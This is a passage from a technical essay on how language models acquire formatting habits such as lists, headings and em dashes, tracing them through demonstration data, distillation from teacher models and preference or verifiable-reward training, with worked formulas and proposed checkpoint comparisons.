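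The training code is also available. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's textbook, *RLHF Book*, includes an exercise that trains the 1-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 on No Robots and prints its answers to a fixed set of prompts every 50 steps. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps it answers concisely and then stops. A tester could add code to count formatting in the answers and use the 500 test prompts in No Robots, which already have human-written answers.

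If 30% of the answers in the dataset contain lists, frequency matching predicts that about 30% of the trained model's answers will too, with a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points for 500 prompts. The margin is much wider for individual categories. About 11% of the full dataset is brainstorming, so the test set probably has about 56 such prompts, and a rate near 50% would have a margin of 13 points. Many brainstorming prompts also ask for a list outright, so they need the screening described earlier.

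Another suggestion in the exercise is to try several learning rates, which control how much the model changes at each step, to see when it overfits and starts producing "template-shaped slop". Adding a formatting counter would show whether overfitting changes how often the model writes lists or only makes the lists more repetitive. The result would come from a very small model, but it would be much easier to interpret because no rater would be involved in the training.

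### Rater preferences that enter through the demonstrations

The main objection to the guideline explanation is that demonstrations already reflect raters' preferences. On this view, people learned what raters like, wrote it into the guidelines and kept the examples that fit. Formatting habits learned through SFT would then still come from rater preferences.

The published evidence partly supports this objection. LAION recommends Markdown to writers and, in the same document, tells the people who rank replies to penalise any that are hard to read because they lack formatting. For InstructGPT, the same team of about 40 contractors produced both the demonstrations and the comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues chose them partly for how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Even LIMA relied partly on preference judgements, because Zhou and colleagues took answers from Stack Exchange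 only if the site's voters had given them a score of at least 10.

Ouyang and colleagues also used their reward model to choose the final SFT model, so raters influenced the choice even though the model had not been through reinforcement learning. This influence was probably small, because selection can only exploit differences that already exist between the candidates. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that an SFT checkpoint is free of rater influence.

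Selecting individual demonstrations by score can have a much larger effect. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rate the answers in two open datasets, Tülu 3's and SmolTalk, and built a new dataset from the best. They kept a multi-turn conversation only if it scored 5 out of 5, and a single-turn answer only if it scored above the median. The prompt also had to have the top quality rating.

The effect of such a filter on formatting is easy to calculate:

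odds of a list after filtering = odds before × (share of list answers kept / share of plain answers kept)

If half of the answers have lists, and the filter keeps 60% of those and 40% of the plain ones, answers with lists rise from 50% to 60% of the data. The effect is stronger if a developer generates several answers to each prompt and keeps only the highest-scoring one. If each of four answers has an even chance of containing a list, and the scorer always ranks answers with lists above plain ones, 94% of the selected demonstrations would have lists. SFT would then teach the model to use lists 94% of the time, without any reinforcement learning.

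Djuhera and colleagues don't report whether the answers they kept had more lists than the ones they dropped, but they have released both datasets with the scores attached, so a tester can count the lists. The tester should compare answers of similar length to the same type of task, because maths answers might have more numbered steps and also score higher for being correct.

The objection is therefore right about some datasets, and filtering with a reward model comes close to the rater-reward account as defined earlier. But the scorer's preference affects the model through the choice of demonstrations, so the demonstrations are the immediate cause of the habit and the scorer is a remote one. Once the developer has fixed the data, SFT pushes the model only as far as the frequencies in that data, whereas reinforcement learning can push it further.

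The two routes also need different remedies. Suppose a developer's demonstrations have lists in 60% of answers, and the developer changes the reward model so that it no longer scores lists higher. The assistant will still use lists about 60% of the time, because a neutral reward does not push the rate up or down. To lower the rate, the developer has to rewrite the demonstrations, change the filter or reward plain answers. Changing the guidelines would affect only future demonstrations.

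For recent models, it is worth checking whether people wrote the demonstrations, since other models generated most of Tülu 3's. Benchmarks may have encouraged the move away from human writers. Hugging Face warns that models trained on No Robots may get lower scores on two popular tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, because the judges are models such as GPT-4, which give higher scores to models distilled from GPTs. A developer who chose training data by those scores would tend to replace demonstrations that people wrote to guidelines with an existing chatbot's answers.

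## Formatting copied from earlier assistants

When a developer uses a chatbot's answers as demonstrations, SFT passes on the chatbot's layout instead of a human writer's. An older model can shape a newer one in other ways too, and how formatting is passed on depends on the method.

### Four ways to learn from another model

The simplest method is SFT on the teacher's finished answers, asterisks and all.

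A developer who has access to the teacher's token probabilities can train the student to match those instead. The usual loss is

loss = Σₜ Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v at position t. This method can pass on a habit through text that doesn't contain it. Suppose a training document continues in prose at a point where the teacher would start a list 70% of the time. Ordinary training would make the student more likely to write prose there, but training it to match the teacher would move it towards a 70% chance of starting a list. A tester who only counted lists in the training documents would miss this.

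The developer can also have an older model judge the student's own answers. The student learns what the judge prefers, which may differ from how the judge writes. This is preference training with a model as the rater, so it fits the rater-reward account better than the imitation account.

Finally, the student can pick up chatbot text from the web during pretraining, without its developer choosing a teacher at all.

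### Early copies of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a series of GPT-2 and LLaMA base models on ChatGPT's answers, with no preference training. Users had posted so many of these answers online that the researchers could build their main dataset without querying OpenAI's API. They used about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people share their chats, plus 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 from Discord servers.

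To measure style, they compared each imitator's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions:

| | LLaMA without imitation data | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |

The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, so it shows roughly the best score an imitator could get. The imitator trained on the most data almost reached that score on lists. This is strong evidence that SFT on a chatbot's answers can pass the chatbot's list habit to another model, even if no raters take part in that model's training.

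The table doesn't show how often the imitators used a list when ChatGPT didn't. A model that put lists in 81% of its answers, whatever the question, would get the same score. The length of the imitators' answers did follow the length of ChatGPT's from question to question, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.67 for ChatGPT with itself. The imitators therefore probably followed ChatGPT's choice of layout to some extent too.

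The copied style made the imitators look better than they were. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score fell from 20% to 15% after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, both models explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the imitator's was completely wrong.

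Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation was a poor way to gain a stronger model's general abilities. But in their own experiments, the same LLaMA model's score rose to 27% when they trained it on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test. Later developers have had more success, especially in maths. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 1,000 solutions from GPT-OSS-120B raised its MATH500 score from 39.8% to as much as 53.4%. Imitation can therefore transfer more than style. The finding about lists doesn't depend on how well imitation transfers abilities.

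### Same answers, different base models

The LLaMA imitators might have formatted like ChatGPT only because any base model would drift towards lists once it learned to answer questions. Ruling this out requires varying the teacher and the base model separately, as *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* did.

They first fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then had the instruct versions of Llama and Gemma answer the same UltraChat prompts, and trained one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on each set of answers. The classifier told the two copies' answers apart 98.9% of the time.

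So the training answers influenced style much more than the base model did, at least for these models. The base model still had some effect, since 59.8% is better than guessing.

Both experiments used the whole text of the answers, including the words. The students may have differed mainly in vocabulary. The researchers used the Markdown-only classifier described earlier on existing models, but not on the fine-tuned students:

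| Group | Chance | Whole text | Markdown only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat services | 20% | 97.1% | 73.1% |
| Four instruct models | 25% | 96.3% | 77.7% |
| Four base models | 25% | 87.3% | 38.5% |

The models in the last two rows differ in the task they were given as well as in their training. The instruct models answered UltraChat prompts, while the base models continued passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. A continued news story would have little Markdown whichever model wrote it, so we can't tell from this comparison whether assistant training gives each model a distinctive layout.

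The sampling settings differed too. The researchers ran the instruct models at temperature zero, which probably made their layouts easier to recognise. They ran the base models at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to repeat tokens it has already used. List markers and asterisks are repeated tokens, so the penalty may have suppressed the formatting that the classifier needed.

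The fine-tuning experiments would be easy to extend to formatting. A researcher could run the Markdown-only classifier on the two Qwen students, or compare each student's adoption rates with its teacher's. Teachers with very different layouts would make the test clearer, because any formatting the students copied would then differ too.

### Why Grok's answers resembled ChatGPT's

The same researchers also looked for resemblances between released models. They took the five chat services and Microsoft's Phi-4, trained a classifier on answers from five of the six, and had it assign the sixth model's answers to one of those five. When they left out Grok, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

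This could mean that xAI trained its model Grok on ChatGPT's answers, or only that ChatGPT had the most typical style of the group. The classifier had to choose one of the five models, even if none was a close match, and it also assigned most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT.

The classifier's results also don't show which model copied the other. With ChatGPT left out, it assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. Those answers came from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Microsoft published its report on Phi-4 that December, so ChatGPT is very unlikely to have learned from Phi-4. Microsoft used a lot of synthetic data to train Phi-4, so any copying more likely went the other way.

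Even a real resemblance between Grok and ChatGPT could have arisen in several ways:

- xAI may have trained Grok on ChatGPT's answers.
- Both companies may have used the same public datasets or hired the same data suppliers.
- Both may have optimised their models for raters with similar tastes.

Court testimony has since made the copying explanation more plausible. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026), Musk conceded on 30 April 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. TechRound, citing the *New York Times* and Reuters, reports that he answered "partly" and later said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Validation sounds more like using a model as a judge than training on its answers. These accounts don't identify which version of Grok was involved, so they don't establish that the version in the classifier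 test learned its style from ChatGPT.

They are even weaker evidence about formatting, because this classifier also read the whole text. It attributed most of Claude's answers to ChatGPT even though Claude used bold text and headers much less often, so wording must have outweighed layout in many of those decisions. Repeating the test with only the Markdown would show whether Grok's formatting resembled ChatGPT's as closely as its prose did.

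### Ministral 3, a documented case

Training records are the best evidence of copying because they identify the teacher model, so no one has to infer it from a resemblance. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French company Mistral made models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters from its own larger models.

Mistral made the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 model by removing layers and other components from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. It then trained the smaller model to match Mistral Small's token probabilities, and repeated the process for the other two sizes. Matching the probabilities alone worked better than combining it with ordinary next-token training. Ministral 3 could therefore have inherited formatting habits before SFT, through both the weights it kept and the probabilities it learned.

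At the SFT stage, the developers switched to a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3, and again trained the model to match its probabilities. Next, in preference training, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimated which one people would prefer. The separate reasoning versions also learned from a language model that graded their answers against a checklist.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often any of these models used lists or headings, but they do describe the student picking up a different habit from its training data. When they added long reasoning traces to the chat model's SFT data, its science and maths scores improved, but its answers also filled with internal monologue and second thoughts. One sample answer includes the line "Wait, but let's check another way". The developers considered this unnatural for a general-purpose chat model.

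The base, chat and reasoning versions are free to download, so a tester could count the formatting in each one's answers and compare it with the formatting in Mistral Medium 3's answers. But the release doesn't include the chat model as it was between SFT and preference training. If the finished chat model used more lists than the base model, the tester couldn't tell whether the extra lists came from Mistral Medium 3 or from the reward model.

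Records can also be misleading when one model rewrites another's answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with R1-Zero's. The reasoning then comes from the original model, but much of the layout may come from the model that rewrote the answers. Anyone tracing a formatting habit should check which model last edited the text.

### Identifying a teacher from the student's answers

Outsiders rarely have training records, so researchers have tried to identify teachers by other means. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, tested several methods on 19 students they had trained, each with one of three known teachers. Random guessing among the four candidates would be right a quarter of the time.

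Measuring the overlap in wording identified the right teacher for every student of Llama 3.3 70B, a third of the students of Qwen3 8B and none of the students of GPT-OSS-120B. Simply comparing how well a student predicts each candidate teacher's answers also worked badly, partly because some models write text that any model can predict easily.

The method that worked was to compare the student with an earlier checkpoint:

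score for a teacher = student's average log-probability for the teacher's answers − earlier checkpoint's average log-probability for the same answers

Text that is easy to predict gets a high log-probability from both models, so the subtraction removes most of that advantage. This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. In one experiment, it worked after the student had trained on only 32 examples. A tester can apply the same idea to formatting by checking whether the student's rate of using each formatting device moved towards the suspected teacher's rate after the earlier checkpoint. Similar rates in the finished models are much weaker evidence, because the student may already have had that rate at the earlier checkpoint.

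The method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven released models, but failed completely when the researchers removed R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers. This limits its use on chat assistants, because many companies hide their models' full reasoning. The method also became much less accurate when the developer had given the teacher unusual instructions for answering. Such instructions could hide the source of a formatting habit too, because a teacher that normally uses bullets can produce a dataset of plain prose when asked.

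A habit is more convincing evidence of copying when few human writers or models besides the teacher model share it, and raters would have no particular reason to reward it. Rawat and colleagues found a possible example in OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use characters outside the basic ASCII set unusually often. They compared how well models predicted o1's text with the original characters and with plain codes in their place. On the researchers' scale, four student models trained on o1's answers scored between 0.057 and 0.073 in favour of the original characters. The highest score for a model with no known link to o1 was 0.037.

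This is one of the few copying tests directly relevant to punctuation, because em dashes and typographic bullets are non-ASCII characters. But the test groups all non-ASCII characters together, so it doesn't show that the students copied em dashes in particular. It also used only 100 maths problems, and the researchers treat it as a clue that needs other evidence.

The owner of a teacher model can add a detectable pattern to its output instead of relying on a natural quirk. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers watermarked the output of two teachers with a statistical pattern in word choice, then trained students on it. They detected the pattern in 79.2% and 81.1% of the students' texts, but in only about 1.4% of texts from students of unmarked teachers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) presents a way of choosing words that makes a student pick up the pattern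 more strongly, with less damage to the quality of the teacher's answers. A detected watermark shows that the student trained on the teacher's text, but the student's bullets may have come from elsewhere, since developers usually combine several sources of data.

**Timing** is most useful for ruling teachers out, because a model can't learn from answers that didn't exist when its developers trained it. It can also support a suspicion that one model learned from another. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and the full QwQ-32B in March 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in between. Rawat and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with the preview and found that it had moved towards R1 much more than towards any other candidate. They call this result preliminary because real models often have several teachers, which may have learned from one another.

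Student models reliably pick up their teacher's habits. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced the words in each answer with their parts of speech and counted short sequences of these. Students of the same teacher shared its characteristic sequences even when they came from different base models.

The method also keeps a candidate from gaining an automatic advantage just because its style is typical. It compares the student's similarity to that candidate with the other candidates' usual similarity to it. This kind of correction would help show whether Grok's resemblance to ChatGPT was unusual.

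Jang and colleagues then followed 13 public series of checkpoints from before distillation through later training. In every series, the student moved closer to its teacher during distillation, and at every later checkpoint it was still closer than before distillation, even after preference training or reinforcement learning. If layout behaves like grammar, a student could keep its teacher's bullets through later training that didn't reward them. Nobody has shown that layout behaves this way, and it may be easier to change than grammar, since a single token can decide whether an answer becomes a list.

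A negative result is hard to interpret. Jang and colleagues found that further SFT could hide an earlier teacher from their method, and that the right teacher was much harder to identify when the candidates were closely related, such as successive versions of one model. Attribution is harder still when a model has several teachers, as OLMo 3 does, although the method did detect both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Dream-7B, whose developers had used answers from both.

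### How the teacher got the habit

Even clear proof of copying identifies only the immediate cause of a habit, and leaves open where the teacher got it.

Mistral's experiments show how raters can influence a model through its teacher. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral Medium 3 as teachers for SFT, one from before preference training and one from after it. The preference-trained version was always the better teacher, and its students kept their advantage after their own preference training. A developer who acts on this result will choose teachers that raters have already shaped. If those raters liked bullets, the student could learn to use them during SFT, before anyone had judged its answers.

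Copying can also strengthen a habit by itself. Suppose a chatbot has a 60% chance of starting a list, and its developer samples training answers from it at a temperature of 0.7. As explained earlier, the lower temperature raises the share of lists to 64%, and a student that matches those answers learns that rate. If another developer then samples from the student at the same temperature, the third model would start a list 70% of the time, and a fourth trained the same way would do so 77% of the time. This calculation assumes that one token decides the layout and that every question has the same starting rate. Under the same assumptions, habits below 50% would fade. For example, a 40% rate would fall to 36%, 30% and then 23%.

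In such a chain, each student would match its own training answers, so a tester who examined only one generation would see only accurate copying. The tester would have to compare several generations to see the growth, which no rater would have caused. But copying couldn't explain why the first chatbot used lists 60% of the time. To explain that, an investigator would need checkpoints from the first chatbot's training, which the owners of commercial assistants rarely release.

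## Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages

Some developers of open models release a checkpoint after each stage of training, often along with the training data. A tester can ask every checkpoint the same questions, count the headings, lists and dashes in the answers, and see at which stage each became more common. All the checkpoints come from one model, so differences in size or architecture can't explain the change.

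*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how assistants adapt to a user's variety of language, lists open model families with suitable checkpoints. The OLMo and Tülu models both come from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model family | Checkpoints after the base model |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | SFT, DPO, an intermediate RLVR checkpoint, final |
| OLMo 2, 7B, 13B and 32B | SFT, DPO, final |
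| OLMo 3, 7B, and OLMo 3.1, 32B | SFT, DPO, final |
| Tülu 3, 8B | SFT, DPO, final |
| Tülu 2, 7B and 13B | SFT, DPO |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | SFT, final |

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Zephyr starts from Mistral 7B. Neither Meta nor Mistral has published its pretraining text, so the OLMo models are better for tracing a habit back to the pretraining text. Developers can replace the files behind a model's name, so the study records each checkpoint's hash, a code that identifies the exact version.

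### Running the comparison

1. Screen the questions for requests that already call for structure, and label each one by type.
2. Give the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints identical input, including the chat template and any default system message.
3. Give the base model a plain question-and-answer prompt, and run the SFT checkpoint on that prompt as well. The extra run shows how much of the difference between them comes from the prompt.
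4. Sample every checkpoint at a temperature of 1 without top-p, with the same length limit.
5. Record adoption rate, density and answer length for each type of question.
6. Count the same devices in the data that the developer used at each stage.

The last step depends on the stage. For SFT, the tester measures the share of demonstrations that contain a list. For DPO, the tester can take the pairs in which only one answer has a list and count how often that answer was preferred. RLVR has no example answers, so the tester has to read the prompts and the checking program. A checker that gives credit for obeying "answer in three bullet points" rewards formatting directly, but only when the user has asked for it.

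Here are some patterns the tester might find, with invented adoption rates for lists:

| Base | Demonstrations | SFT | DPO | Final | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | The demonstrations made lists common, and later training left the rate alone |
| 15% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | Preference training amplified the habit |
| 15% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% | RLVR amplified the habit |
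| 15% | 60% | 60% | 36% | 36% | Preference training reduced the habit |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | The base model already had the habit, and later training kept it |

### How reward pushes a rate past the demonstrations

SFT moves a model's rate of formatting only as far as the rate in its demonstrations. Training on reward can push it past that rate, and the formula for preference training given earlier shows how far.

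In RLHF, the developer usually keeps the model close to a reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and r(y) is the reward. The second sum grows as the model drifts away from the reference, and β sets the price of that drift. The model that does best on this objective has

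π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose that there are only two kinds of answer, that the reference model writes a list with probability p₀, and that a list earns Δr more than prose. If the trained model writes a list with probability p, the objective is (apart from a constant)

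p Δr − β [p log(p / p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))]

Raising p slightly adds reward at the rate Δr. It adds penalty at the rate β times the difference between the new log odds and the old ones. Training gains by raising p until the two rates are equal, at which point

log odds of a list after training = log odds before + Δr / β

If the SFT checkpoint writes lists in 60% of its answers, the odds of a list are 1.5. When a list's advantage equals β, the odds become 1.5 × 2.718 = 4.08, and the rate rises to about 80%. If 60% of the demonstrations also had lists, copying them accurately would not produce the higher rate, so the increase points to reward.

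| Rate before | List costs β | List earns β | List earns 2β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 23% | 45% |
| 60% | 36% | 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 77% | 96% | 99% |

Changes in percentage points can misrepresent how strongly training favoured a format. The same reward that raises the share of answers with lists from 60% to 80% would raise the share with headings only from 2% to about 5%. A tester who looked only at percentage points would conclude that training favoured lists much more than headings, although the change in log odds is the same. The small change is also hard to detect. With one answer to each of 300 questions, the number with headings would rise from about 6 to 15, and the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

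The formula applies to each question separately, so the overall rate can also mislead. Suppose a model uses lists in 60% of its answers because some questions always get a list and the rest never do. The reward then changes nothing, because no question gets both kinds of answer. If half the questions get a list 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the same reward raises the average from 60% to 75% rather than 80%. For this reason, it is worth sampling several answers to at least some of the questions.

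The low-temperature distortion described earlier also affects comparisons between checkpoints. If a single token decides the layout, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 would make the gap in log odds between two checkpoints 1.67 times too large, and any estimate of the reward based on that gap would be too large by the same factor.

### Estimating the reward from preference pairs

The preference data provide an independent estimate of Δr. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that one answer beats another with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δr)). If answers with lists win 55% of the pairs in which only one answer has a list, Δr is about 0.2. Developers often set β to about 0.1 in DPO, so even this seemingly mild preference would make Δr / β equal 2, enough in theory to raise a 60% rate to 92%.

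DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but actual training may stop well short of it because developers run DPO for a limited time on a fixed set of pairs, many of them written by other models. The formula is therefore better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. If the response with a list was rejected in most of the mixed pairs and the DPO checkpoint still uses more lists than the one before it, the tester should look for another cause.

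Even a correct prediction would not show that anyone liked lists for their own sake, since answers with lists may be chosen because they are longer or more accurate. Separating the effect of formatting on a reward model's scores from the effects of other features requires an experiment that changes the reward.

RLVR can also take a model above its demonstration rate without any raters, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with maths solutions. If the finished model overshoots, the tester therefore needs the DPO checkpoint to tell whether the overshoot arose before RLVR. Some developers also leave out the drift penalty in RLVR. The formula then sets no limit, and even a tiny advantage for lists could push the rate towards 100% if training continued long enough.

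### What happened in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3

Qiu and colleagues have published the closest thing to this test. They put 263 open-ended questions to the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They measured how much the two models' answers differed from each other at every stage.

Many differences in formatting and organisation between the two models became pronounced at SFT. By the final checkpoint, later training had widened the difference in whether they used headings and narrowed the difference in how densely they used list items. A tester should therefore track each formatting feature separately, because an overall score could hide both changes.

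The evidence about SFT is weaker than the evidence about later stages. Only the base models needed worked examples, so Qiu and colleagues treat those models as a reference point and not as a directly comparable stage. Even the plain set of examples had some structure. In one example, Qiu and colleagues removed the asterisks that made the labels "Movie Title:" and "Literal Opposite:" bold but kept the labels, and a base model could copy that pattern.

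A larger difference between two models does not show that either one formats more. For headings, the measure is the share of answer pairs in which one model uses a heading and the other doesn't. If the models use headings at rates p and q, that share is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Suppose, for simplicity, that each model has the same rate for every question. Very different changes can then produce the same increase in the measure:

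| Change after SFT | Model A | Model B | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models use more headings | 10% → 30% | 10% → 30% | 18% → 42% |
| Only model A uses more | 10% → 40% | 10% → 10% | 18% → 42% |
| Both models use fewer | 90% → 70% | 90% → 70% | 18% → 42% |

List density has a similar problem. If two models go from 4 and 2 list items per 100 words to 2 and 1, the difference between them halves, but one still uses twice as many as the other. A smaller difference could mean that the models became more alike, or that both used fewer list items.

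Qiu and colleagues plot the heading rate at each stage but don't state the numbers, which we need to find out whether preference training increased formatting. They have released their code and data, so a tester can calculate the heading and list rates for both model families and compare them with the rates in the demonstrations and preference pairs. Until someone does this, their results show only that formatting continued to change after SFT, not that rater reward increased it.

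### Which tokens each kind of training changes

Comparing token probabilities shows what each training stage changed in more detail than counting lists in finished answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models trained by SFT with models trained by RLVR on problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition. At positions where training had clearly changed the probabilities, SFT more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three, while RLVR mainly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly.

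Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, made a similar comparison after training models on reasoning problems built from computer programs. SFT changed more tokens than reinforcement learning did, and many of those tokens were related to formatting. The starting models, such as Qwen3-4B, had already been through assistant training, so even a model with an established layout can learn a new one from demonstrations.

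Both results fit the arithmetic of how reward changes a device's frequency. Suppose a base model opens 1% of its answers with a heading. Training on demonstrations can raise this to 60% if 60% of the demonstrated answers open with one. For reinforcement learning to do the same, headings would need a reward advantage of about five times β. SFT is therefore the more likely explanation when a rare device suddenly becomes common, and reinforcement learning becomes more plausible when the model already used the device regularly.

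However, neither study included raters. A reward for correct maths is unlikely to change a model's use of headings, and a reward model that scored headings highly could have affected quite different tokens. We therefore can't tell from these studies how much preference training changes formatting.

### Features for style inside the model

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied preference training by examining the model's internal activity instead of its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as code syntax or flattery. They froze two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and added a small adapter that could only turn features up or down at one layer. They trained it on pairs of answers scored by a reward model.

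An automated system then labelled the features. "Style" covered Markdown, lists and punctuation, among other things, while "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety. The loss in the table measures how badly the model fits the preference pairs, so lower is better:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style features as a share of active features, before training | 19% | 12% |
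| The same share after training | 50% | 42% |
| Loss without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with the adapter's changes to alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss with its changes to style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The bottom row is the most informative, because a feature can become more active without helping the model fit the preferences. Switching off the changes to style features undid about 58% of the smaller model's improvement and 21% of the larger model's. Doing the same for alignment features undid about 1% and 6%. The adapter therefore relied heavily on presentation features to satisfy this reward, especially in the smaller model.

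This is some of the best internal evidence for the rater-reward account, but an active style feature doesn't necessarily produce an unrequested list. Ferrao and colleagues measured the features on text from the preference dataset and didn't count formatting in new answers. Their style category also mixes lists with ordinary punctuation, and the automated labels agreed only moderately to fairly well with hand-assigned labels. Both Gemma models had already been through assistant training, so the result is evidence about how formatting is amplified, not where it first came from.

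The adapter also damaged the models more than a developer would accept in a product. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the smaller model's score fell from 53% to 7% and the larger model's from 76% to zero. An adapter limited to one layer may rely on style more than ordinary preference training does. Running the same analysis on the SFT and DPO checkpoints of a released model, and counting the lists in their answers, would help settle whether it does.

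### The family tree of OLMo 3

A series of checkpoints can look tidier than the training behind it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe three lines of OLMo 3 models that start from one 7-billion-parameter base model:

```
Base
 |-- Think-SFT -- Think-DPO -- Think
 |       |
 |       '-- Instruct-SFT -- Instruct-DPO -- Instruct
 |
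 '-- RL-Zero (six versions)
```

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The developers trained Think-SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then trained Instruct-SFT from that checkpoint, rather than from the base model, on about 2.2 million further examples.

Qiu and colleagues' sequence for OLMo 3 goes from the base model straight to Instruct-SFT, so the step they label SFT covers both the Think-SFT and Instruct-SFT rounds. This could hide a large change. Suppose lists appear in 15% of the base model's answers, 70% of Think-SFT's and 40% of Instruct-SFT's. A tester who skipped Think-SFT would think the Instruct data raised the rate, when it lowered it. Adding Think-SFT to the comparison solves this, provided the tester removes its reasoning before counting lists, since users may never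 see that reasoning.

The Instruct data may not have erased everything the model learned as Think-SFT. Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied each checkpoint's answers were on 15 tasks. Think-SFT lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct-SFT typically recovered about 40% of that loss. If formatting behaves similarly, Instruct-SFT could keep some of QwQ's or R1's layout, particularly for requests that its own demonstrations rarely cover. But it may not, because the diversity figures come from an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers that mostly reflect its meaning. Qiu and colleagues found that a different embedding model hardly registered formatting. Its similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with whether two answers matched in their use of lists, and about zero with whether they matched in their use of headings.

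The Instruct demonstrations add several more possible teachers, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If a formatting device becomes more common at Instruct-SFT, the model could be imitating any of them. The em dash may be the most useful device for telling them apart, because Goedecke reports that GPT-3.5 did not overuse it and Freeburg found that GPT-4.1 used it heavily. If em dashes became much more common at Instruct-SFT and were concentrated in the GPT-4.1 demonstrations, that would be good evidence that the model learned the habit from GPT-4.1.

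### Whose preferences the DPO stage contains

Preference training with DPO does not always depend on raters' judgments. For Think-DPO, the developers used about 200,000 pairs made by a method called Delta Learning, which generally takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so nobody has to compare the two. If the stronger model uses more headings, DPO will favour headings even though no rater preferred them. This is closer to imitation than to rater reward, although it happens during preference training and can make the trained model use headings more often than the stronger model does.

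For Instruct-DPO, the developers used about 260,000 pairs. They took the prompts from the same pool but turned the thinking mode off, and they added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. The two lines also differ in their starting checkpoint, conversation lengths and number of pairs, so comparing them can't by itself show that the GPT judge caused any extra formatting in Instruct-DPO. A better approach is to split the pairs by how the developers made them and see whether answers with lists won more often among those the GPT model judged.

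A training stage's measured effect depends partly on the checkpoint it starts from. DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line but only 4% in the Think line, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Think-SFT having little diversity left to lose. Formatting can run into a similar limit. If one line enters DPO with lists in 60% of its answers and the other in 95%, a reward advantage for lists equal to β would raise the first by 20 percentage points and the second by 3. A tester could easily mistake this gap for a difference in the preferences.

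The final stage for both lines is RLVR without a drift penalty, so the reward formula doesn't apply. This stage slightly increased average diversity in Think and slightly reduced it in Instruct. The developers used the same method in both, which suggests that the effect depended on the model it was applied to. A claim that RLVR increases or decreases formatting would also need to specify that model.

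### What RL-Zero can isolate

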